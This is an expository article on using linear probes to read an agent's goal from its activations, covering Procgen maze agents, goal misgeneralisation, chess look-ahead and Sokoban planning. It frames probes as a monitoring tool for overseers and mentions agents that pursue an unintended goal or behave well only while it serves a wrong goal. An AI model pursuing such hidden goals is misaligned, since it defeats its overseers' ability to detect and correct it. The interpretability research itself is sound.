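# Linear probes for goal representations in agent activations

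## What is a linear probe, and what counts as a goal inside an agent?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen property from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers began using probes around 2015, on networks that process language or classify images, to find out what information those networks carry between input and output. They have since used probes on agents, which are networks that act in an environment step by step, such as game players and robot controllers. In an agent, researchers can also look for its goal. If a probe can detect the goal before the agent reaches it, a person watching could learn what the goal is without waiting for the result.

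The value of a probe's reading depends on how the researcher trained and tested the probe, and on what they counted as a "goal" when labeling the data.

### A mouse in a maze

A convenient running example is a maze game from Procgen, a suite of video games with algorithmically generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the player as a mouse that earns a reward for finding the only piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25, and there are too many for memorising routes to help much. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) describes an agent that receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, including the mouse and cheese, at every step. The agent picks one of 15 actions, although the maze needs only up, down, left and right, and it has 500 steps to reach the cheese.

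The agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into probabilities over actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as

π_θ(a | s) = P(Aₜ = a | Sₜ = s),

the probability that an agent with parameters θ takes action a at time t when the state is s. At a fork where the cheese lies up the left branch, a well-trained mouse might put 0.95 on "left" and scatter the rest. Letting the policy run from a starting position produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. One complete run is an episode.

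The parameters θ, also called weights, are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same in every maze. The image enters the network as 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Later layers repeat this process until the last one gives the action probabilities. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change whenever the image changes.

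### The probe and its formulas

Take the activations of one layer at one time step and write them as a list h of d numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached to each layer of an image network a classifier of the form

p = softmax(Wh + b).

Suppose the property of interest is which quarter of the maze holds the cheese. There are four classes, so W is a table of four rows and d columns. Each row gives every activation a weight and adds up the products, b shifts the four sums, and the result is a list z of four scores. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

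softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct class. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. For a layer of 256 activations, the probe has 4 × 256 + 4 = 1,028 trainable parameters, far fewer than the network itself.

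Where the label is a quantity, such as the cheese's column and row, the probe is a linear regression:

(x̂, ŷ) = Vh + c.

Here V and c minimise the squared distance between predicted and true position. Researchers often add a penalty λ‖V‖² to discourage large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to that of always guessing the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and a probe can score below 0 on new data. Ridge regression can also be used for classification. *MotionMEM* (2026), a study of a robot policy, fits one ridge regression per class to a 0-or-1 indicator and predicts the class with the largest output.

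The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which measure temperature in many places at once without changing it. They block the probe's training signal from reaching the network, because it would otherwise add the information the probe is meant to detect.

A larger probe would often predict better than a linear one, but a sufficiently powerful classifier could locate the cheese from the raw pixels, without the agent. No layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image did, since the layer computes everything from the image, but it can put that information into a more convenient form. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the picture, but nobody could read them quickly enough to escape the lion. A linear probe tests whether a weighted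 sum of the layer's activations is enough to recover a property. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network, and that the network may not use a property that a probe can decode.

### From episodes to a test score

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the whole procedure to OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They ran it in simulation on ten tasks, all of the kind "pick up this bowl and put it on the plate", until they had five successful episodes of each. At every time step they stored the activations of all 33 layers, 4,096 numbers per layer. Small programs read from the simulator whether the bowl was on the table, whether the gripper held it, and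 so on, and the researchers paired these labels with the activations from the same time step. They dropped any label that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, because a probe could be almost always right about it by always giving the same answer. They then trained two probes for each layer, and accuracy on held-out episodes was above 0.90 in most layers.

To apply the same method to the mouse, we would run it through 1,000 mazes, record h and the cheese's position at each step, train the probe on 800 of the mazes, and test it on the remaining 200.

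Splitting the data by maze matters because all rows from the same maze share a label. If each run lasts 30 steps, the table has 30,000 rows but only 1,000 cheese positions. With a random split by row, step 17 of a maze could land in the training set and step 18 in the test set, though their images differ by only one move of the mouse. A probe could then score well by recognizing the walls and repeating the label it saw in training, without learning how the network encodes cheese in general. Lu and colleagues call this temporal leakage and keep each episode whole on one side of the split. *MotionMEM* does the same, and also gives every episode equal weight in the score so that long episodes don't count more.

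Splitting the data at random does not always inflate a probe's score by much. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used three ways of splitting the data to test probes for a slowly changing quantity, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process generating a text. Median R² was 0.986 when training and test positions were mixed at random, 0.970 when the test positions formed a separate block, and 0.976 on entirely different sequences. For one kind of process, however, R² declined steadily as a parameter of the process increased, and only the two stricter splits revealed this. The cheese in a maze does not move during an episode, so a random split would probably inflate a maze probe's score more.

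Splitting by episode can also leave the same maze in both the training and test sets. If the mouse runs one maze five times, all five runs should go in the same set. Lu and colleagues had five episodes of each task, and across their tasks the objects start in the same places except for two bowls, so splitting by episode alone can still test a probe on a scene used in training. *CORA* (2026) probes agents that have to remember whether to find a ball or a key. It avoids this problem by storing only one vector per environment, the final hidden state. Over 1,000 environments, with 80% used for training, a single linear layer identified the right object 98.8% of the time from the paper's own memory design and 80.2% of the time from Mamba, a common sequence model. Always guessing the more frequent object would be right about 52% of the time.

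### Three things called a goal

If the maze contains a red gem as well as the cheese, and the mouse walks to the gem, a researcher could describe the mouse's goal in any of three ways.

One meaning of "goal" is the visible target, which here is the cheese that the game rewards. Anyone can label its position from the image before the mouse moves. A probe that predicts this label shows that the layer encodes the cheese's position in a linearly readable form, but the same could be true of a mouse that doesn't seek cheese.

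Another possible label is the eventual outcome, which here is the gem, because the mouse ended up there. The researcher can assign this label only after the episode ends, by copying the outcome back onto all the earlier steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses labels of this kind for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. For each square of the board, the label gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or NEVER if it will not do so again. A probe that gets these labels right from the activations at an early step has predicted the agent's future behavior, which a description of the current board does not explicitly contain.

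The remaining answer is a fixed objective, which here is whatever makes this mouse seek gems in maze after maze. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional attitudes, which persist while inactive and which it would encode in its weights. A fixed objective is the same at every step of every episode, so every label would have the same value and a probe would have no differences to learn from. Lu and colleagues discarded their near-constant labels for this reason. A probe on a single agent's activations can therefore miss a fixed objective entirely.

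In the ordinary game, with one piece of cheese and a competent mouse, the visible target and the eventual outcome are the same in every episode. The two label columns are then identical, so training on either gives the same probe, and we can't tell from any score which of the two it has found. The labels can differ only when the mouse fails or has something else to go to. *CORA*'s 98.8% is for a visible target in this sense (or at least one visible earlier), because the environment determines whether the ball or the key is correct regardless of what the agent does next. The robot study's label should-move-towards(bowl) comes from the detector programs and records what the task calls for at that stage, although its name sounds like an intention. Lu and colleagues kept only successful episodes, so what the task called for and what the robot did next could hardly differ.

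Labels taken from behaviour have their own weakness, because the situation alone may predict them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding agent attempted each of two tasks ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, is 0.90 over the twenty runs but 0.50 within either task, which is no better than chance. On full benchmarks, the same method reached 0.945 overall and still 0.50 within tasks. Similarly, if the gem in the maze is usually next to the start and the cheese is far away, the layout alone will predict "gem". A probe on activations therefore needs to be compared with an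 observation baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input.

### Scoring when most squares are never visited

Labels of the kind that Bush and colleagues use are also lopsided, because an agent leaves most of the board untouched. On a 10×10 grid, for example, the mouse might still step onto 10 squares and never onto the other 90. One "probe" ignores its input and always answers "never". A second probe finds 8 of the 10 squares the mouse will visit and wrongly marks 9 of the other 90.

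| | Always "never" | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Visited squares found | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| F1 for "never" | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for "visited" | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

By accuracy the empty answer wins. The F1 score looks at one class at a time and combines precision, the share of the probe's answers for that class that are correct, with recall, the share of the class's true members that it finds:

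F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For "visited", the second probe has a precision of 8/17 = 0.47 and a recall of 8/10 = 0.80, so its F1 is 0.59. For "never", it has a precision of 81/83 = 0.98 and a recall of 81/90 = 0.90, so its F1 is 0.94. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores. The rare class therefore counts as much as the common one, which reverses the ranking of the two probes.

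Real data show the same pattern. Bush and colleagues trained a baseline probe on only the raw contents of each Sokoban square. Its F1 was 0.90 on NEVER, 0.00 on three of the four directions and 0.23 on the fourth, for a mean of 0.23 over all five classes.

Macro F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable, because two formulas share the name, as *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) points out. The other formula averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. It would give the second probe 0.78, and in bad cases the two formulas differ by as much as 0.5. Other studies use different corrections. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports the fraction of the possible improvement over the majority guess that a probe achieves, (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is that of the majority guess. The second probe scores −0.1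 on this measure, which, like plain accuracy, puts it below the majority guess. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, the mean recall over the classes, which is 0.85 for the second probe and 0.50 for the constant answer.

### Internal target information

An argument from AI alignment research gives a reason to expect that agents contain information about their goals for a probe to find. If a mouse takes the correct turn at every fork in mazes it has never seen, the mechanism that selects its moves must have some information about where the cheese is. This is because two mazes can have the same walls but the cheese at opposite ends, and so require different first moves. The mechanism needs this information before the mouse reaches the cheese. It is called internal target information.

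In the simplest case, a thermostat compares the room's temperature with a stored number, which is its target. A system that plans by simulating the results of its actions needs some way to rank those results, and that ranking contains its target information. When an agent searches mazes for cheese, the cheese's position changes from maze to maze, unlike the thermostat's number. A network with fixed weights and no other memory has to hold that position in its activations, where we can look for it with a probe.

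The argument depends on how efficiently the mouse reaches the cheese. Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves no loops, so a mouse that keeps to the left-hand wall will eventually reach the cheese without any information about it. Only an agent that takes a fairly direct route to its target from varied starting points must hold information about the target internally. The argument also doesn't show that this information sits in one layer or that a weighted sum can recover it.

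Overseers have the most reason to want to read an agent's goal from its activations, because its behaviour can mislead them. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps failing may have the right goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and that an agent with the wrong goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. A related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. There may be no sign of this in its earlier behaviour. Even harmless behaviour can be hard to interpret. In one experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a language model crossed a grid containing a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. These moves are consistent with the key being either a goal or a distraction. An overseer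 who could read the goal from the activations in time could stop the agent before it acted.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a definite goal inside an agent to read. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used a separate classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment, because many different settings of the weights can solve the same task and they did not look at activations. The result is evidence against finding fixed objectives in weights, but it has little bearing on whether activations show where a given mouse is going in a given maze.

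Their other objection is harder to dismiss. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow will reach the cheese every time without representing cheese internally. Its internal information about the target only has to be good enough to pick the right moves in the mazes it has encountered, and a probe labeled "cheese" will work equally well on a mouse that is looking for yellow things.

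## Can the target's location be read from a maze-solving network?

Researchers have trained decoders on navigation agents since 2016, at first more often to predict the agent's position than its destination. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, used first-person 3D mazes. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, then restarts at a random spot and has to find its way back. A linear classifier used the agent's frozen activations to predict which square it was on, out of 50 in the small mazes and 135 in the large ones. In a small maze whose goal moved between episodes, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time for the best agent and about 50% for two simpler ones.

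Better navigation did not always make an agent's position easier to decode. In an I-shaped maze with the goal in one of four arms, an agent with two memory layers earned more reward than a simpler agent (252 points against 203), but the classifier identified its position only 68.5% of the time, against 87.8% for the simpler agent. Mirowski and colleagues suspect the maze's symmetry is the cause, because diagonally opposite arms require the same turns and the policy does not need to distinguish them. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the simpler agent's formed four clusters, one per goal location, while those from the better agent's policy layer formed two. A goal probe on that layer might have done poorly even though the agent kept returning to the right arm.

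Later studies came closer to finding the target's location in a network's activations. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) examined a network that receives its current view and an image of the place it should reach. Its activations grouped mainly by target image, as expected when that image is an input. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) reports that the hidden states of agents sent to an object or a point encode the target's direction, and that those of agents sent to a point also encode progress towards it.

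Knowing what an agent can see is not enough to predict what a decoder will find in its memory. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) used a decoder to recover a map of the surroundings from the memory of agents without vision. The same analysis found no conclusive evidence of a map in agents that also had a depth camera, perhaps because agents that can see their surroundings have less need to remember them.

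### The cheese networks

Most of the maze probing described here uses networks from one project. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what an agent learns when two different goals fit its training levels equally well. In the ordinary Procgen game, a mouse has to reach cheese that can be anywhere in the maze. The team instead kept the cheese in the top-right corner throughout training, following an idea of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. They saw a clear case of goal misgeneralisation when they then placed the cheese at random, because the mouse ignored it and still navigated to the corner.

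They also trained networks with the cheese placed anywhere in a region at the top-right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. With larger regions, the mouse reached randomly placed cheese more often, but it still favoured the corner until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this task with fixed-size mazes built from randomly placed blocks.

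In another version, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the trained mouse went to the gem 89% of the time. So a mouse could learn to look for yellow things.

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) closely studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, using the same weights at every position, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations (32,768 in total). Each activation depends mostly on the nearby part of the maze. The network works without memory because its input shows the whole maze at every step.

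In mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, this mouse gets the cheese 69.1% of the time. Turner and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 8,000 mazes, using only four distances from the maze layout, such as the one from the cheese to the corner. It correctly predicted the mouse's choice in 83.3% of 2,000 further mazes. A probe that predicts this choice from the mouse's activations therefore has to beat 83.3%, not just the 69.1% that always guessing the cheese would achieve.

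### Probing for cheese, mouse and gem

Colognese and Jozdien (2023), in *High-level interpretability*, used the Langosco networks to test whether a layer's activations reveal the position of the agent's target more clearly than that of an irrelevant object. They compared three networks with the same architecture. The cheese network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region and reaches it fairly consistently in mazes up to 25×25. The corner network trained with cheese in a single square, rather than the 5×5 region used for the network above, and it ignores cheese elsewhere. The third network was untrained, with random weights.

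They ran about 1,500 maze images through each network and trained two kinds of linear probe on most of the convolutional layers. A full-image probe takes all the activations of a layer as one long list and predicts the object's column or row by regression. A convolutional probe looks at one grid position at a time. It takes the values of all the channels at that position and predicts whether the object is there. For the layer halfway through the network, the two probes would compare as follows if they used every channel:

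| | Full-image probe | Convolutional probe |
|---|---|---|
| One example | a whole maze | one grid position |
| Inputs per example | 32,768 | 128 |
| Examples from 1,500 mazes | 1,500 | 384,000 |
| Prediction | column or row of the object | object here, yes or no |
| Score | R² | mean accuracy |

The full-image probe has more than twenty times as many weights as there are mazes, so it could fit its training data perfectly without learning anything general about cheese, and only its score on new mazes is informative. The convolutional probe applies the same 128 weights at every position, so it can't easily memorise mazes, but it can only detect local signs of the object. Its accuracy can also be misleading, because the cheese occupies roughly one position in 256 and a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 99.6% of the time. Colognese and Jozdien give 0.5 as the baseline score, which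 makes sense only if positions with and without the object count equally.

In their first experiment they probed all three networks for the cheese. They predicted that its position would be easiest to read from the later layers of the cheese network, because the other two networks can choose their moves without it. The cheese network did score higher than the other two in the middle and later layers. The cheese was equally visible to all three networks, so visibility cannot explain the gap. The natural explanation is that training on widely scattered cheese made the network preserve or sharpen information about the cheese's location. With only one network of each kind, though, some of the gap could be due to chance differences between training runs.

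The untrained network still scored above 0.5 with the convolutional probes. Its random filters turn the yellow cheese into an unusual combination of channel values, which a probe can learn to recognise. Because the filters are small, this combination stays near the cheese. The network's residual connections also carry earlier activations forward by adding the input of a block of layers to its output. Colognese and Jozdien saw the scores jump just after these additions. Therefore, only the gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores is evidence about the effect of training.

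The convolutional scores were higher in the early and middle layers than near the output. Colognese and Jozdien suggest that late layers represent something more like "go left" than the location of an object. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer of the 5×5 network correspond to "go up", "go right", "go down" or "go left". These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5×5 squares, but often lead to the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Once a network has converted a location into a direction, it no longer needs to carry the location, so a low score near the output does not mean that the network never used the location.

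The second experiment used only the cheese network, in mazes that contained a red gem as well as the cheese. The right move depends on the positions of the mouse and the cheese, but not the gem. Colognese and Jozdien therefore expected that, in the middle and later layers, scores would be high for the mouse and cheese and low for the gem, and the results matched.

Being harder to see may not be the only reason the gem scored badly. At the input layer, its position was harder to decode than the cheese's, but the mouse's was harder still, and the later layers tracked the mouse well. The gem's scores in the cheese network were about the same as in the untrained network, which suggests that training did not make the gem's position more readable. This is a weaker result than showing that the network had discarded the gem's position.

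The probe's high scores for the mouse's position may be less impressive than they look. The mouse starts at the bottom left of every maze, and the game centres small mazes in a frame of fixed size. If the images showed the mouse at or near its start, its position would depend almost entirely on the maze's size, and a probe could infer it from the maze's outline.

A cleaner version of the gem experiment would train two agents, each to seek a different object, and compare both objects in both agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a suitable environment. Its 8×8 mazes can contain a rewarded object and a distractor that has no effect on the reward, chosen from 12 combinations of colour and shape. Making each object the goal for one agent and the distractor for the other would keep an object's visibility from being mistaken for its relevance.

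Colognese and Jozdien turned their second experiment into a simple test for overseers, who would stop the agent if the gem scored higher than the cheese. The test correctly identified the cheese as the target, and the method also worked to some extent when a yellow star replaced the gem. However, the method requires a list of candidate objects, and it could not identify the corner network's goal because the top-right position could be read from all the networks.

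They describe the work as initial exploration, not a rigorous analysis. They also corrected their earlier use of a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information, which is the total amount the activations reveal about the cheese's position by any decoding method. A reader pointed out that this could not be right, because no layer can contain more of that information than the image does. A probe's score, however, can rise from one layer to the next, as it did for the mouse.

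### Near-perfect scores in a bilinear network

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained their own Procgen mouse. Its network multiplies the outputs of two filters instead of applying a non-linear function to the output of one, which makes the weights easier to analyse mathematically. It plays about as well as an ordinary network. They created 2,000 mazes with cheese at square (8,14) and 2,000 with no cheese, and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two groups apart.

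| Where the probe reads | F1 |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 99.88% |
| Outputs of the six residual blocks | 99.88–100% |
| Convolutions inside those blocks | 0–69.07% |
| Fully connected layer | 68.36% |
| Action logits (the scores behind the action probabilities) | 81.20% |
| Value output (the network's estimate of future reward) | 2.73% |

With equal numbers of mazes in the two groups, a probe that always predicts "cheese" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. A probe that always predicts "no cheese" has an F1 of 0, although it is also right half the time. The 68.36% at the fully connected layer is therefore barely above the score for always predicting "cheese", and the 2.73% at the value output means the probe almost never detected the cheese. Of the scores below 99%, only the 81.20% at the logits is clearly better than guessing.

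Even the drop before the logits may not mean that information was lost. In networks of this type, the logits are normally weighted sums of the activations in the fully connected layer. A linear probe on that layer could then reproduce any linear probe on the logits, so with ideal training it should score at least as well. It probably scored lower because its training was imperfect.

The table also shows that the 100% score comes mostly from information about the cheese that was there from the first layer and that the residual blocks passed on. A residual block adds the result of its own convolution to its input. The activations going into the blocks already scored close to 100%, while the convolutions alone scored about as badly as a constant answer.

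The probes may not have learned anything about location either. Every piece of cheese in the data was at (8,14), so a probe that detected yellow anywhere in the image would have scored just as well as one that checked the right square. Testing for location requires data in which the location varies. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), which applied linear decoders to a transformer in a grid world, drew 600 tasks from the training set because that set had 21 different goal locations, whereas the two held-out sets had two each.

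Oozeer and colleagues wanted to go beyond decoding and show that their probes were causally relevant. They arranged a probe's weights in a table W, with a row for each channel and a column for each grid position, and split it into components:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ sᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each component pairs a mixture of channels, sᵢ, with a map of positions, vᵢ, and has size σᵢ. A probe for one mixture of channels at one square would have a single component. Here the largest component accounted for only 30% of the variance, and it took 16 components to reach 90%. Among the patterns in the preceding layer that feed the largest component, the strongest positive one responds to many things but most strongly to cheese. The strongest negative one suppresses the responses to everything else, so together they act as a cheese detector.

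This analysis explains how the signal that the probe reads arises, but it doesn't show that the mouse relies on it. Oozeer and colleagues also removed parts of the network, chosen channel by channel without reference to the probe, and watched the mouse in 20 mazes with a limit of 200 steps each. When they removed the whole last convolutional layer, the mouse still solved the mazes but took longer. Keeping the two strongest patterns per channel restored its normal performance. Two per channel were also enough when they cut down all the convolutional layers at once.

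These removals show that a small part of the network is enough to solve mazes. Testing whether the mouse uses what the probe found would have required changing the probe's direction in the activations and checking whether the mouse still went to the cheese. Turner and colleagues came closer to this test in the 5×5 network, where they edited eleven channels that track the cheese.

An accurate probe may not identify a unique direction in the activations to change. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, for linear probes on a model that solves mazes as puzzles, high accuracy did not guarantee a reproducible direction.

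### Targets in plain view and targets out of sight

Near-perfect scores are unsurprising when the cheese is plainly visible in the input. Suppose that some weighted sum of red, green and blue gives 1 for cheese-coloured pixels and 0 for all others, and call the result m(x, y) at column x and row y. If the cheese covers a single pixel, its column is

x̂ = Σ x · m(x, y),

where the sum runs over the whole image. This is a linear function of the raw pixels. Real images are messier, but a linear probe could come close to finding the cheese without any network at all. This is why the first convolution already scored 99.88%, and why comparisons with the raw input and with untrained networks matter so much in mazes.

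*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tried to use probes to compare ways of representing the target in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a given point in a maze. The researchers trained a multilayer probe to predict how long the robot would take to get there, and it scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on the raw coordinates, a random transformation of them and a learned representation. They gave up on probes for this comparison because any representation that distinguishes one goal from another contains everything needed to work out the distance, so a sufficiently flexible probe succeeds on all of them.

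Probe results are more informative when the answer is not in the input. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) studied a six-layer transformer trained on recorded behaviour in a grid world. The recorded agents pursued a series of subgoals that were not labelled in the data. Linear probes could decode the current subgoal from activations deep in the network. The network must have inferred the subgoal from the behaviour, whereas the cheese's location could be read from the first layer of the bilinear network. However, the decoded subgoal belongs to the recorded agent and not necessarily to the network. Near the output, the probes did worse on networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, a decline similar to what Colognese and Jozdien saw in their mouse agent.

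A network may also have to compute a property of a maze that is in full view. One label in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* is whether a path connects the start to the goal. For this label, non-linear probes clearly outperformed linear ones on one of the model's two internal states. Unlike finding a yellow square, which takes only local information, establishing that a path exists requires following it through the maze.

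Agents with memory allow a third kind of test, because the clue to the target may be gone by the time the agent has to act. The ball-or-key probes in *CORA* are one such test, and their scores did differ between networks. *ALER* (2026) separates what an agent remembers from what it has to work out. Its agents see a cue, then reach junctions where the correct turn depends on both the cue and a set of rules. With one rule, which inverts the cue, probes on the hidden state decoded the cue, the rule and the required turn perfectly. With three rules combined, they still scored 0.98 for the cue but only 0.70 for the required turn.

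When the researchers trained and tested the probes only on successful episodes, the score for the required turn rose to 0.87. One explanation is that in failed episodes the agent had worked out the wrong turn, so its activations did not match the label. But in successful episodes the agent takes the required turn, so the probes may have been reading its next move.

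## Can a game-playing agent's intended outcome be read before it acts?

An outcome the agent hasn't yet brought about is harder to label than a visible target such as the cheese. If four boxes could each go to any of four targets, the board doesn't determine which box will go where, so the researcher has to wait until the episode ends to label the outcome.

Labels made this way apply only to the agent that produced them, because another network, or the same network after more training, may play the same board differently. They also record what the agent did, which may differ from what it planned ten steps earlier. If the agent changed its plan, a probe that read the earlier plan correctly will be marked wrong. When the board allows only one sensible solution, the board alone is enough to predict the outcome.

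### Two turns ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used chess puzzles with known solutions, so they did not have to wait for the game to play out. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but they studied only its policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network takes one board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can examine what it represents at a particular square.

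The team started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve them, and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles. Each has a single best line, which starts with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. The probe had to predict the destination square of the third move from activations computed before the first.

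Let h_y be the activations on square y, and h_t those on the square where the first move lands. Apart from a constant, the probe gives square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t),

and a softmax over the 64 squares turns the scores into probabilities. Training chooses the tables U and V. This probe is bilinear: it is linear in each of the two lists but multiplies them together, which makes it somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. It also needs to know the first move, which the researchers take from Leela's output.

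After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, and uniform guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. The probe can therefore learn something from the board layout alone, but most of its accuracy depends on what Leela learned in training.

However, the labels are the best moves, not the moves Leela later chose. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so the two are very likely to match, just as a competent mouse's destination matches the location of the cheese. We therefore can't tell from the 92% figure whether the network represents its own next move or a fact about the position.

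A separate experiment tested whether Leela relies on what it stores on that landing square. The researchers used activation patching, replacing the square's activations at layer 10 with those from a slightly altered board. This lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. They also patched the other squares, except the one altered on the board and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

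Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this result, finding that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on "forgotten" puzzles and concluded that look-ahead runs normally on them, but learned priors then override it. If so, Leela can represent a good continuation and still play a different move.

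### Sokoban, with labels from the agent's own play

Bush and colleagues took their labels from the agent's later actions. Their Sokoban boards are 8×8 grids with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 more for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 at every step.

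The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network. It is convolutional, like the maze networks, but also recurrent, which means that it carries activations over from one step to the next. The researchers probed the cell state, which is part of this memory. The network runs all three of its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer's cell state is an 8×8 grid, the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers at each position. The network learned from 250 million steps of play and had no built-in game simulator or search procedure.

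Besides the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, the team labelled the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Suppose the agent stands in column 1 of a row, with a box in column 2 and a target in column 4. It pushes the box right twice and does not come back. Before it moves, the labels are:

| | Column 1 (agent) | Column 2 (box) | Column 3 | Column 4 (target) |
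|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent will next arrive from | never | left | left | never |
| Box will next leave towards | never | right | right | never |

After the first push, both labels for column 2 become "never", because they concern only what is still to come.

The smaller probe reads the 32 numbers at one position and scores five classes (four directions and "never"), so it has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters. The larger one reads a 3×3 patch and has 5 × 9 × 32 = 1,440 parameters. The researchers trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. The training episodes contain 106,600 steps with 64 labelled squares each, or about 6.8 million examples, so probes this small can memorise little of the data.

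Averaging the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues give for each class produces these macro F1 scores:

| Probe input | Agent, one square | Agent, 3×3 patch | Box, one square | Box, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The patch doubles the score of the raw-observation probes but adds at most 0.08 to the others. The network therefore seems to store what will happen on a square mostly at that square's own position.

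Probes on the activations far outperform the observation baseline, but that baseline is weak. A one-square baseline uses only the contents of its square, such as a wall or a box, while the cell state at the same position has received information from the whole board. The comparison shows that the probe did not compute the route from nearby squares, but it doesn't show how well a stronger predictor could do with the whole board.

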